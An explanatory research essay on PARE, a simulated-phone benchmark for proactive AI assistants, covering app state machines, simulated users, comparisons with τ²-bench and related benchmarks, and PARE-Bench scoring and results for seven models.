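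In MobileGym, a specification file controls each app's navigation, and a program can also analyse that file without starting the app. The program can find the shortest path to every screen by listing the screens within one step of the start, then within two steps, and so on. For PARE's Contacts app, this method would show that changing a number takes at least four actions from the home screen. The six-step example takes two more because it includes a search, which is unnecessary if the user already knows the identifier, and a return to the home screen, which the task doesn't require.

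### Where screens are hard to model

Anyone modeling an app as a state machine has to decide what counts as a screen, and contacts apps differ even on the basic pattern of list, detail and edit screens. In a tutorial from the Dojo Toolkit, a library for building web apps, the contacts app has only two views, and editing is a mode of the detail view. In a contacts tutorial for Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, tapping a group of contacts opens a new screen on a small device but only updates a panel next to the list on a large one. A state machine written for the small-screen version would therefore include a navigation step that doesn't exist in the large-screen version.

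#### Unsaved drafts

In PARE's Contacts app, the user supplies the changes and saves them in one action. Calendar, Reminder and Email are closer to real apps. Their editing screens have a separate action for each field, such as "set title" and "set location", followed by an action that saves or discards the changes.

Until the user saves an edit, the phone holds a draft that isn't entirely part of either the screen or the stored data. If the user has typed a new title for an appointment but not saved it, an assistant that looks up the appointment through the API will still get the old title, even though it has just observed the user typing the new one. The assistant has to combine what it reads through the API with what it has seen the user do.

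Drafts also have to survive interruptions. In Wu and colleagues' MobileGym, a user can type half a message in the simulated WeChat, switch to Alipay to make a transfer, and come back to find the message still there, because MobileGym hides the background app instead of closing it. Refreshing the browser works like restarting the phone, clearing temporary state such as the open apps but keeping the saved data.

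#### The back button and screens with several entrances

In a plain FSM, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the user got there. This is a problem for the back button. In PARE's Apartment app, the user can open a flat's Detail screen from Home, Search or Saved. Going back should return the user to whichever screen they came from, but the transition function can give only one next state for going back from Detail.

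The screen that follows an edit can also depend on what came before it. In PARE's email app, the user can open the Compose screen from the mailbox or from an open email, and sending or discarding the draft returns them to the previous screen. In Reminder, cancelling an edit leads to Detail if the reminder already existed and to List if it was new.

One solution is a separate Compose state for each entrance. This becomes impractical when screens with several entrances follow one another, because the number of copies multiplies. Apps usually keep a stack of visited screens instead. Opening a screen puts it on top of the stack, and going back removes it and reveals the one below.

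An FSM with an unlimited stack is a pushdown automaton, which is more powerful than an FSM alone. If the stack has a maximum length, the machine is finite again, though with many more states. PARE's formal description puts the navigation stack in the history part of the state, which has a size limit.

Real Android apps can also override the back gesture. The example app in Google's *Update your app to support future predictive back gesture* displays web pages and intercepts the gesture. As long as there is an earlier page to return to, the gesture goes back one page inside the app, so the user may have to repeat it several times to leave.

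Wu and colleagues rank the possible uses of the back button. If a permission dialog is open, it receives the command first. Next come the notification shade, the keyboard and the app's own page. If none of them uses the command, the phone returns to its home screen. An agent that presses back with the keyboard open may therefore only close the keyboard and need a second press to leave the page.

PARE's instructions give the simulated user three system actions (open, switch and home) but no back button for the whole phone. Omitting it avoids most of these complications, but also means that PARE doesn't reproduce some common mistakes, such as pressing back once too often and leaving the app.

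#### Pop-ups

A pop-up usually leaves the page behind it visible but blocks that page's buttons. If the state machine used a single state for the page with and without the pop-up, that state would include actions the user can't take. MobileGym therefore gives pop-ups, side drawers and tabs their own states, even when they belong to the same page.

This is one reason realistic apps need so many states. Wu and colleagues count 100 page addresses in their simulated WeChat alone, about three times the number of screens in all nine PARE apps combined. They note that this count understates the number of distinguishable screens because it leaves out pop-ups and tabs. PARE's table of states contains no pop-ups.

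In a real app, the company's servers may trigger a pop-up, such as an advertisement or a request for a rating, without any action by the user. MobileGym can represent such content as part of its controllable data, but it doesn't reproduce the servers' unpredictable behaviour. Neither kind of state machine helps much with a pop-up that its designer didn't foresee.

#### Shortcuts

Many apps let users skip a screen. PARE's email Detail screen offers both "start compose reply", which opens a Compose screen where the user fills in the draft, and "reply", which apparently replies without opening that screen. Users can also create a contact directly from the contact list, whereas creating a note takes them to an Edit screen.

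These choices affect how many steps a task takes, so the simulated user's action count partly reflects how the developers designed each app. Two tasks that seem equally long on a real phone could take different numbers of steps in PARE.

Shortcuts can also lead from one app into the middle of another, and a separate diagram for each app would not show these connections. According to a comment in gaiatest, test code for Mozilla's discontinued phone system Firefox OS, the screen for editing a contact can open either from the Contacts app or from a menu that another app uses to request it. MobileGym copies Android's version of this mechanism, in which an app sends the system a request, such as to share a picture, and the system finds an app that can handle it. If several can, the user gets a menu.

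### Maps that agents build for themselves

In PARE and MobileGym, developers write the state machine before the test starts. For MobileGym, they first explore the real app by hand and note how its screens, buttons and back button behave. AI coding agents then build the simulated app. Automated checks compare it with the navigation specification, and a developer compares it with the real app. Wu and colleagues report that a typical everyday app takes three to four person-days, including the exploration.

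An agent can only make the transitions that the finished state machine includes. If the developers forget the transition from Detail to Edit, no agent can edit a contact in the simulation, however capable it is.

An agent can also build its own state machine to map an app as it explores. *Agent-SAMA*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that does this for apps in existing benchmarks. The system records each screen it sees as a state and each action as a transition. Four specialised agents share the work, using the map to plan, to check whether an action had the expected effect and to recover from mistakes.

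In one example, the agent makes a mistake while copying a shop's address from a maps app, probably by tapping the wrong place. Its map of earlier screens includes the search results page, where the address was still visible. The agent chooses that page as a safe state, plans a route back and tries the step again. Without this record, it would have to work out where to go from the current screen alone.

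A map like this can be wrong in ways that the environment's own state machine cannot. The agent may mistake two similar screens for the same one, or fail to recognise a screen because its content has changed. The map also includes only the transitions the agent has tried or can guess. If it shows a button leading to the wrong screen, the app still opens the right one, and the agent has to correct the map.

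In papers about agents, "state machine" can also refer to the agent's own workflow. In *UFO3* (2025), each state is a step that runs some code and then determines which step comes next, whether another agent should take over and whether the task is finished. Such a machine contains no information about an app's screens, so a paper's use of a state machine doesn't by itself mean that its environment restricts which actions are possible.

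The results for Agent-SAMA are encouraging, but the tests were small. With the map, the system completed 21 of 25 tasks on Mobile-Eval-E, a benchmark of multi-app tasks, while the earlier system Mobile-Agent-E completed 18. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, SPA-Bench, Agent-SAMA completed 16 and Mobile-Agent-E completed 15. Two of the researchers judged the outcomes, and a third settled disagreements.

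The recovery figures on SPA-Bench are more informative because there were more errors than tasks. Agent-SAMA recovered from 42 of 63 failed subtasks, and Mobile-Agent-E from 37 of 70. Guo and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which mattered. Without the checks on what should be true before and after each action, success fell from 84% to 72% on Mobile-Eval-E and from 80% to 70% on SPA-Bench. Without planning, it fell to 52% and 45%, so the map accounts for only part of the system's performance.

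## Why the simulated user must step through screens

PARE's simulated user steps through screens mainly to give the assistant something to observe before it offers help. This is a good reason to make the user act in steps, but a weaker reason to reproduce every screen.

### Two interfaces to one phone

The simulated user and the assistant work on the same stored data, but only the user's actions depend on the screen. Nathani and colleagues write the user's set of actions as a function of the current screen (S_app) and the app in the foreground (S_global):

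A_U: S_app × S_global → subsets of all user actions

While the assistant observes, its set consists of read actions, proposals and waiting, whatever the user has open:

A_A = A_read ∪ A_propose ∪ {wait}

When the user accepts a proposal, the assistant also gets the functions that change data. What the assistant can do depends on the user's answer and not on the screen.

ARE also restricts who can use its tools by assigning roles to them. Those roles stay the same for the whole run, whereas PARE's restriction changes as the user moves between screens.

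### Nine actions for the owner, one for the assistant

Suppose Jane sends an email suggesting lunch on Friday at noon, and the phone's owner wants to put it in the calendar. The phone shows its home screen and no apps are open. With the actions that Nathani and colleagues list for the Email and Calendar apps, the owner needs nine steps:

| Step | Owner's action | Screen afterwards | What the assistant can infer |
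|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Email | Mailbox | The owner may have noticed the notification |
| 2 | Open Jane's email | Email detail | The owner has now seen the full text |
| 3 | Go home | Home screen | The owner has left the email without replying |
| 4 | Open Calendar | Agenda | The owner is checking Friday or about to add something |
| 5 | Start a new event | Edit | The owner is adding something |
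| 6 | Set the title | Edit | It is the lunch with Jane |
| 7 | Set the time | Edit | The owner has agreed to Friday at noon |
| 8 | Add Jane as an attendee | Edit | The owner has almost finished |
| 9 | Save | Agenda | There is nothing left to help with |

Step 3 is necessary because the user can open a new app only from the home screen. If Calendar were already running in the background, the user could switch to it directly and save a step. Adding a location would take one more step.

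The paper's list for the agenda screen also includes "add calendar event by attendee", which might cut the route to five actions. But *ARE* lists a function of that name among the environment's tools, and it apparently represents another person adding an event to the owner's calendar. A simulated owner who used it would take a shortcut that a real calendar app does not have.

The assistant doesn't need to open the email, because the notification includes the full text. It can create the event with one call to `add_calendar_event`, passing the time and attendees as arguments. In an example scenario in *ARE*, a verifier looks for this kind of call and checks its start time and attendees. A careful assistant would also check the calendar for conflicts, send its proposal, and report back, but only the `add_calendar_event` call changes the calendar.

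If the owner accepts an offer right after reading the email, they take three actions (open Email, open the message, accept) instead of nine.

The longer route also gives the assistant more chances to offer help, because it gets a turn after each of the owner's actions. With a flat API, the owner would read the email in one call and create the event in the next, so the assistant would have only one chance, between the two calls. With screens it has seven, one after each of steps 2 to 8, although later offers save the owner less work.

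In the published experiments, the user takes one action per turn and a run lasts at most ten turns. Adding the lunch comes close to that limit, so with two unnecessary actions the owner would run out of turns before saving the event.

This slowness also makes the user less likely to do the assistant's work. PARE's formal definition counts a goal as achieved if the combined actions of user and assistant fulfil it, so a fast user could finish the task alone and make a useless assistant look successful. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) avoids the same problem in its customer service experiments by using a setting where the simulated customer has no tools, so that success reflects the agent's actions rather than the customer's.

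### What each of them knows

The user and the assistant also differ in what they can see. The user's notification of Jane's email shows only the sender, the subject line and perhaps the beginning of the text, while the assistant gets the whole email. The assistant also sees every action the user takes, but the user can't see what the assistant looks up in the background.

The assistant isn't told the owner's goal. In an example from Nathani and colleagues, the scenario instructs the user's model to schedule a meeting with Alice after an email about it arrives, while the assistant's instructions describe only its general role as an observer and helper. The assistant therefore has more information than the owner about what is on the phone, but less about what the owner intends to do.

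### The case for making the user navigate

Nathani and colleagues' case for the screens comes down to four claims:

1. People can do only what the current screen offers.
2. Their steps reveal what they want.
3. An offer of help can therefore come too early or too late.
4. A test of proactive help has to reproduce those steps.

#### People can do only what the screen offers

This is mostly true, but phones have shortcuts. An owner can often answer a message from the notification, or ask a voice assistant to create a calendar event without opening any app. PARE has few such shortcuts apart from switching between open apps.

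A state machine can include such shortcuts by treating a voice command as an action available on every screen, as answering a proposal already is in PARE. The user would still have a limited set of actions, so a slightly looser version of the claim still holds.

Voice commands are a different problem for the argument, because an owner who says "put lunch with Jane in my calendar" has stated the goal, so a proactive assistant has nothing to infer. Owners who use many shortcuts also give the assistant less time to offer help. PARE's longer routes may therefore give the assistant more chances to help than it would have with either kind of owner.

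#### Their steps reveal what they want

In the lunch example, opening Calendar straight after Jane's email is a strong but ambiguous clue. The owner may be about to add the lunch or may be looking for an excuse to decline it, and only the next few steps show which. If Jane had offered a choice of Friday or Saturday, the time the owner enters in step 7 could be the assistant's only evidence of which day the owner chose.

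In other scenarios the steps add little. Nathani and colleagues describe one in which an email arrives about the budget for the owner's apartment search. The assistant reads the email, checks the saved apartments, finds several that cost too much and offers to remove them. It can come up with this idea from the email and the stored data alone. The owner's navigation mainly shows whether the owner has read the email yet.

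The assistant's instructions let it base a proposal on either the user's actions or a notification that calls for action. Seeing the user's steps probably helps it infer goals much more in some scenarios than in others. Researchers could measure this by running the same scenarios with the user's actions hidden from the assistant.

#### Help can come too early or too late

An assistant that has read a whole email can offer to schedule the lunch it mentions when the simulated user has seen only the subject line. The user may then ignore the offer and open the email first. Nathani and colleagues call this response "gather context" and treat a high rate of it as a sign that an assistant makes its offers too soon. It followed 15% of offers from Gemini 3 Pro and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

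Nathani and colleagues trace the idea that timing is important back to Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for interfaces in which both the person and the software can take the initiative. Under those principles, software should weigh its confidence against the consequences of being wrong before it intervenes.

PARE's screens matter mainly for offers that come too late. An offer can come too early because notifications are shortened and the owner hasn't yet opened the item. This would also happen with a flat API, as long as the owner had to make a call to read the full email. An offer can be more or less late only if the owner's task has several steps, so that some of the work is already done when the offer arrives.

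#### A test has to reproduce those steps

This claim goes further than the other three justify. *ProPerSim* also describes a simulation that trains and tests assistants on timely suggestions, but in home scenarios. Its simulated user has a detailed personality and rates how well each suggestion fits its preferences and situation. To test timing, researchers need a user whose activities take place over time and who responds to the assistant, but those activities don't have to be in phone apps.

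PARE runs the owner's steps in the simulated apps. When the owner saves the lunch, the calendar contains a new event, which a verifier can check and the assistant can look up. If the assistant creates the event first, the owner no longer has to. A written description of someone adding a lunch to a calendar would neither create an event nor change when the assistant had already created one.

A simpler restriction might achieve much of this. PARE could offer the user all the functions of the foreground app, without screens inside it. The lunch example would then take five actions: open Email, read the message, go home, open Calendar and add the event. The assistant would still see the user move from Email to Calendar, probably the most informative moment in the sequence. But it would no longer see the user fill in the form, and it would have three opportunities to help instead of seven.

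Nathani and colleagues did not test PARE with a flat-API user, so it is unclear how much the screens inside each app contribute. The screens matter most in tasks where the owner fills in a long form, because the assistant can take over halfway.

### Is the assistant's access realistic?

PARE gives the assistant direct access to every function, which few assistants on real phones have. One argument for this is that it separates deciding how and when to help from operating a screen. PARE's assistant may fail to help with the lunch because it misunderstood the email, chose a bad moment or called the wrong function, but not because it missed a small button. Researchers studying goals and timing therefore have good reason to give the assistant direct access.

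PARE probably overestimates how often an assistant would complete tasks on a phone where it has to tap through the same screens as the owner.

The assistant also sees every action the user takes, which on a real phone would require the operating system to keep a log and share it. Nathani and colleagues argue that such assistants should run on the phone itself, so that the log never leaves the device. They also think that giving the assistant a list of actions instead of everything visible on the screen is good for privacy. In PARE, though, this adds little protection because the assistant can read the user's emails, messages and appointments anyway.

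A list of named actions omits some details the assistant might see on a real phone, such as the owner scrolling past a message twice or starting to type a reply and deleting it. These details may be some of the best clues about what the owner is hesitating over.

### τ²-bench: a phone without screens

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives a simulated user a phone to operate, but without screens. The benchmark tests customer service agents in three domains. In the airline and retail domains, the simulated user can only talk. In the telecom domain, the user has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. Half of them check something, such as the network status, and the other half change something, such as airplane mode. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records.

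τ²-bench calls its setup "dual control" because both the agent and the simulated customer can change the shared environment. The customer's tools form a flat API, so the customer can call `toggle_airplane_mode` at any moment without opening the settings or finding the right menu.

In one task, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't see or change either. It asks the customer to check the network status, learns that airplane mode is on and asks them to turn it off. There is still no signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card, and the customer reports that the phone doesn't recognise it. The agent tells the customer to take the card out and put it back in, and the signal returns. The verifier checks that the phone has service.

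Some problems require both the agent and the customer to act. If a customer's mobile data doesn't work abroad, the agent may have to enable roaming for the line in the company's system while the customer turns it on in the phone's settings.

A program builds the tasks by combining small faults from 15 groups. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check that it is gone. The program confirms that each task is solved when all its fixes are in place, and not before. It produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose a balanced set of 114.

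A simulated user with tools might solve the problem without the agent, which is also a risk in PARE. Barres and colleagues deal with this by instructing the simulated customer to use a tool only when the agent asks for it, and to perform only one action at a time. The agent doesn't see the customer's tool calls, so it has to rely on what the customer says about the results.

| | PARE | τ²-bench, telecom domain |
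|---|---|---|
| What limits the user's actions | The current screen and app | An instruction to act only when asked |
| How an interaction begins | The user goes about a task, and the assistant may offer help | The customer reports a problem |
| What the agent sees of the user's actions | Every action | Only what the customer reports |
| Who makes the changes on the phone | The user, or the assistant with the user's consent | The customer, on the agent's instructions |
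| What the agent mainly has to do well | Infer a need and choose the moment | Find the fault and give clear instructions |

This comparison supports the argument for screens mainly in cases where the agent has to interpret the user's steps rather than dictate them. The support agent in τ²-bench decides what the customer does next, so it would learn nothing about the customer's goal from watching the customer go through the settings menu. PARE's assistant doesn't control the owner's actions, so it has to learn from what the owner chooses to do.

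Screens would still make τ²-bench more realistic in another way. On a real support call, the agent may have to explain where to find the airplane mode setting, perhaps to someone who doesn't know what "settings" means. One of the benchmark's simulated customers is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, but she can turn off airplane mode in a single step. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice.

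### Could a prompt impose the same limits?

PARE could have given the simulated user every function and told it to act as if it had only those on the current screen, instead of building state machines. Its prompt already contains some instructions of this kind, such as that a user in the Contacts app cannot directly check emails. Would a prompt alone have been enough?

Barres and colleagues' results suggest that building limits into the environment reduces the simulated user's mistakes. Two annotators checked each conversation in a sample for mistakes by the simulated user, played by GPT-4.1. They found 47 errors in 100 airline conversations and 20 in 50 retail ones, where only the prompt controls what the customer does. They found 8 in 50 telecom conversations, where the environment also limits the customer. The rates of errors serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task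 were 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively.

In all eight telecom errors, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could transfer it to a human colleague. None involved a wrong action on the phone. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the tools and the phone's observable state, which limit what the customer can make up.

However, the comparison is not controlled. The telecom domain also has different subject matter, and a program assembled its tasks from tested parts. The difference in serious errors is based on only six cases in retail and three in telecom.

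*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a newer evaluation, found the opposite pattern. Seven models played the customer, and GPT-5.5 played the agent in every run. A run counted as faithful only if the simulated customer followed every applicable rule in its instructions. All seven models did worst in telecom, the only domain where customers have tools, with scores from 25% to 78%.

The most common violation was giving information before the agent had asked for it. One customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number, although the prompt says to wait for the agent's questions. In another run, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so airplane mode stayed on.

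These two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Jain and Sandhu also compared the customers' tool calls with the changes each telecom task required, without using a language model as a judge. A required change was missing in 54 of 658 runs, or 8%, far fewer than the runs in which the customer broke some rule. Tools seem to keep a simulated user's actions mostly in line with the task but have little influence on what it says. The rule-breaking figures are also less certain than the count of missing changes, because one model both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and a single person checked a sample.

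Other work on τ²-bench also suggests that tools alone don't make a simulated user reliable. *InfoPO* (2026) rewrote the simulated customer's prompts because conversations ended too early and customers used tools incorrectly, and it needed a separate prompt for telecom. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that customers with their own tools, personalities and phone settings are less predictable than customers who only talk.

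PARE's simulated user has few opportunities to reveal information too soon or to claim an action it never took, because it communicates with the assistant mainly by accepting or rejecting proposals. A model instructed to stay on the current screen may fail to follow the instruction, just as Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers failed to wait for questions. This does no harm if functions for other screens aren't on the model's list, because the model can't call them.

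Prompts can be unreliable, and PARE's own prompt is a small example. According to the prompt, the simulated user can always accept or reject a proposal, but according to the rest of the paper, those actions appear only when a proposal is pending. The list of available actions determines what the user can do, regardless of the prompt.

The state machine can't control the simulated user's judgement, though. The model playing the user decides whether to accept an offer, under instructions to be "EXTREMELY STRICT". PARE relies on a prompt for this decision, as τ²-bench does for the customer's patience.

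Prompts may be better at limiting what a simulated user knows than what it does. *AppWorld-UL*, an extension of the AppWorld benchmark, tells its simulated user which facts it knows and which it doesn't. Its designers consider this more reliable than leaving the user unconstrained or giving it overly rigid rules. In PARE, the user doesn't need to be told that it hasn't read an unopened email, because the model hasn't yet received the text.

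### The cost of guiding a user

τ²-bench can also show how much harder a task becomes when someone else has to carry out part of it. Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three ways:

- In the default mode, the agent talks to the customer, who operates the phone.
- In the "no-user" mode, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools itself, including those of the phone.
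- In the "oracle plan" mode, the agent gets the full list of correct actions in advance but still has to guide the customer through their part.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than when it controlled everything. o4-mini's score dropped by 25 points. Both models had the same company rules and access to the same fixes, so much of the difference must come from asking questions, explaining and interpreting the answers.

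In the no-user mode, the agent also starts with a neat summary of the problem and a description of what counts as solving it. In the default mode, it has to get this information from the customer. The 18 and 25 points therefore reflect the work of finding out what is wrong as well as giving instructions.

The oracle plan helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The plan removes most of the reasoning while leaving the conversation intact, so the gain shows that reasoning also limited performance. Long tasks remained difficult with or without a customer. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success in the default mode fell close to zero and the advantage of working alone shrank.

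The simulated customer's personality also affected how well agents did. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator than with the anxious librarian. When the customer had no described personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

PARE's assistant faces a similar difficulty. It can fill in the calendar itself, without talking the owner through the event form, but it needs the owner's consent first, and an owner who hasn't yet read Jane's email may not give it. PARE has no direct counterpart to the no-user mode, because an assistant that could act without asking would no longer have to choose the right moment to ask.

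The 2025 scores are no longer a good measure of the best agents. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists a top score of 99.1%. In Jain and Sandhu's experiments, GPT-5.5 solved between 83% and 97% of the telecom tasks, depending on which model played the customer. Leading models can evidently guide a simulated customer through most of these repairs.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Sierra's successor benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, corrects some of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and outside audits prompted many of the corrections. Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 as the customer raised one agent's retail score from 57.0 to 80.7. In telecom, however, the same four agents ranked in the same order with each of three simulated customers.

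## What PARE-Bench measures and what it found

PARE-Bench is the set of 143 scenarios that Nathani and colleagues use to score assistants in PARE. In their April 2026 results, the best assistants achieved the user's goal in 42% of runs. A run can fail because the assistant misunderstood what the user wanted, made its offer at a bad moment, or made mistakes after the user accepted. PARE-Bench therefore reports several scores besides success that roughly indicate what went wrong.

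### One episode from start to finish

In the apartment scenario mentioned earlier, the user is looking for a flat and has saved several listings in the Apartment app. An episode can go like this:

1. An email about the monthly budget for the search arrives. The user gets a shortened notification, and the assistant gets the whole email.
2. The user acts first and takes one action, such as opening the Email app.
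3. The assistant sees this action and then has up to five steps. It can only read data, so it looks up the saved apartments and compares their rents with the budget. Its turn ends when it waits, makes a proposal or runs out of steps.
4. Several apartments are over the budget. The assistant proposes removing them and lists which ones.
5. On the next turn, the user can accept, reject or carry on with something else, such as reading the email to check the figure.
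6. If the user accepts, the assistant gets the functions that change data and up to ten steps to use them. It removes the listed apartments and reports back.
7. The verifier checks that only apartments within the budget remain on the saved list.

The assistant works under different instructions before and after the user accepts an offer. While it observes, it must make specific offers, such as finding a time for a meeting with Bob, rather than vague ones, such as helping with Bob's email. The instructions also warn against making an offer after every user action, because "THIS WILL ANNOY THE USER". After the user accepts, the assistant must carry out the approved task exactly, without sending progress updates.

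In the published experiments, one model did both jobs. For real phones, Nathani and colleagues envision a small model on the phone that observes and a larger one in the cloud that takes over only after the user accepts, but they have not tested this arrangement.

### A leader and a follower

Nathani and colleagues describe these episodes as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before responding. In PARE, the user is the leader and the assistant is the follower.

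In Stackelberg's market, the leading firm also anticipates how its competitor will respond. PARE's user pursues its own task and has no instruction to plan around the assistant, so the term describes only who moves first and who sees what.

The formal model also gives the assistant a reward of +1 when the user accepts a proposal, −1 when the user rejects one, and 0 otherwise. It adds a separate reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the user's goal has been achieved. Nathani and colleagues suggest training assistants on these rewards, but the acceptance reward alone would not teach an assistant to wait, because an offer that the user ignores for coming too early gets 0 rather than a penalty.

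### How PARE-Bench calculates its scores

Two scores describe the assistant's offers:

acceptance rate = accepted proposals ÷ all proposals

proposal rate = turns with a proposal ÷ all turns

A lower proposal rate is better if everything else is equal, because frequent offers are annoying. But the rate means little on its own, since an assistant that never offers anything would have the lowest possible rate, 0%.

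The other scores concern the outcome. Each assistant attempts every scenario four times. Let s₁ to s₄ be the results of the four runs, with 1 for a run in which the user's goal was achieved and 0 for any other. PARE-Bench averages three quantities over the 143 scenarios:

success rate = average of (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) ÷ 4

success in at least one run (Success@4) = average of max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

success in all four runs (Success^4) = average of min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

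A scenario that succeeds in two of its four runs adds 0.5 to the first sum, 1 to the second and 0 to the third.

The verifier checks the combined result of what the user and the assistant did, so a run succeeds even if the user removes all the expensive apartments without the assistant's help. An assistant can also make an excellent offer and still fail because the user rejects it. The success rate therefore measures the user and the assistant together, even though the results table lists it under the assistant's name.

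The table doesn't include an assistant that always stays silent, so it doesn't show how often the user succeeds alone. The results for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest assistant, give a rough idea. The user accepted only 18% of its offers, and the goal was achieved in 3.0% of runs. Even if the user did all the work in those runs, 3.0% is small compared with the leading assistants' 42%, so most of their successes probably depended on their help. This assumes that Gemma's offers didn't distract the user from finishing.

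### Writing and checking the scenarios

A coding agent wrote the scenarios. Nathani and colleagues built it with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, and gave it PARE's code and a list of apps that each scenario had to use. The agent worked in four stages:

1. It wrote a description of the scenario, which a language model compared with the existing ones to avoid duplicates.
2. It wrote code to fill the apps with starting data.
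3. It wrote the schedule of events, along with a correct series of actions for the user and the assistant.
4. It wrote the conditions for success.

After each of the last three stages, a program ran the scenario with the scripted actions in place of the two language models. If the run failed, the coding agent got the error and tried again. Finally, a person checked that the scenario made sense, its events were realistic and its conditions for success were correct.

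The scripted run proves that the scenario has at least one solution. It can't show whether the conditions would also accept a different good solution or reject a bad one, so the benchmark relies heavily on the human check for that.

A later project suggests how much human review can find. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to write scenarios for testing proactive assistants. All 400 scenarios had passed checks by a program and a model before two human reviewers looked at each one. Both reviewers approved only 214. After a third reviewer settled the split decisions, 111 scenarios still needed revision.

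### The results for seven models

Nathani and colleagues tested four proprietary models and three small open-weight ones that might run on a phone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini simulated the user. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which show the assistant's average number of read-only tool calls per run.

| Assistant | Success rate | At least one of four runs | All four runs | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Read actions |
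|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1 | 64.3 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 67.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0 | 60.8 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 78.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 17.5 | 28.1 | 70.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 71.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5 | 35.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 63.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 58.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 8.8 |

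These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The later benchmarks described below test newer models but use different scenarios, so they don't show how far PARE-Bench scores have risen.

The standard errors for the success rates are at most 1.5 percentage points, but they reflect only the variation between runs. A different set of 143 scenarios could easily have moved the leading scores by another three points. The frontier models would still be far ahead of the small ones, but the order among the top four is less certain.

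#### Similar success, different behaviour

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude had almost the same success rate, but Claude made offers in 12.8% of turns and Gemini in 19.1%. The user also accepted a larger share of Claude's offers. Someone who dislikes interruptions would probably prefer Claude, although Gemini ranks first by success rate.

GPT-5 made offers more than twice as often as Claude. Multiplying proposal rate by acceptance rate gives roughly 20 accepted offers per 100 turns for GPT-5 and 10 for Claude, yet GPT-5 had a lower success rate. The user must therefore have accepted many offers from GPT-5 that didn't lead to the goal, either because they addressed something else or because GPT-5 failed to carry them out. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that an assistant understood the user's goal.

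Qwen 3 4B, a small model, had nearly the same acceptance rate as Gemini 3 Flash but less than half its success rate. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble executing a task than recognising it, which is the main argument for their plan to let a small model observe and a large one execute. The conclusion is plausible for Qwen but not for Gemma, whose offers the user seldom accepted.

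#### The same scenario, four times

Claude's percentages mean that it succeeded at least once in 87 of the 143 scenarios, including 26 where it succeeded every time. It never succeeded in 56, and in the remaining 61 the outcome changed from run to run.

Some of this variation comes from the simulated user, which is also a language model and may open a different app or reject an offer it accepted in the previous run. The scenarios also differ in difficulty. If Claude's chance of success had been 42% in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once in 89% of them and all four times in only 3%.

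Nathani and colleagues compare consistency by dividing the share of scenarios a model completed in at least one of four runs by the share it completed in all four. The ratio is 3.3 for Claude and 17 for Llama, and they call the smaller models "far less consistent". But this ratio rises steeply when the success rate is low, so it exaggerates the difference. Counting only scenarios in which a model succeeded at least once, Claude succeeded in 69% of its runs and Llama in 42%, so Llama is still less consistent, but by a much smaller margin.

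Other kinds of tasks show a similar drop. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on deliveries, visits to shops and restaurants, and travel bookings, where the agent had to work out the user's preferences from past interactions. With the full history available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's o3 both solved about 65% of tasks at least once in four runs, but DeepSeek solved 27% all four times and o3 only 17%.

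#### Looking before offering

The four frontier models made about 20 read actions per run, compared with about 17 for Qwen and Llama and 9 for Gemma. Nathani and colleagues take this as a sign that an assistant has to gather enough information to infer the goal correctly. With only seven models, though, stronger models may just read more and also do everything else better.

Pei and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They compared reminders that different models gave at the same moments in the same scenarios. Human judges accepted 59% of the reminders when the assistant had first read something relevant in the user's files or databases, and 41% when it had not. After adjusting for the moment and the model, acceptance was still 9 points higher when the assistant had done this reading. This is also a correlation, but the model's general strength can't explain it.

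### Accept, reject or keep looking

Nathani and colleagues also separated rejections from the "gather context" responses described earlier, in which the user ignores an offer and looks for more information. The table gives the user's first response to each assistant's offers, in percent. The remaining 2% to 6% of offers got no answer because the run reached its turn limit.

| Assistant | Accept | Reject | Gather context |
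|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.1 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.6 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 7.4 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5 | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.3 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 15.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0 | 6.4 | 74.7 |

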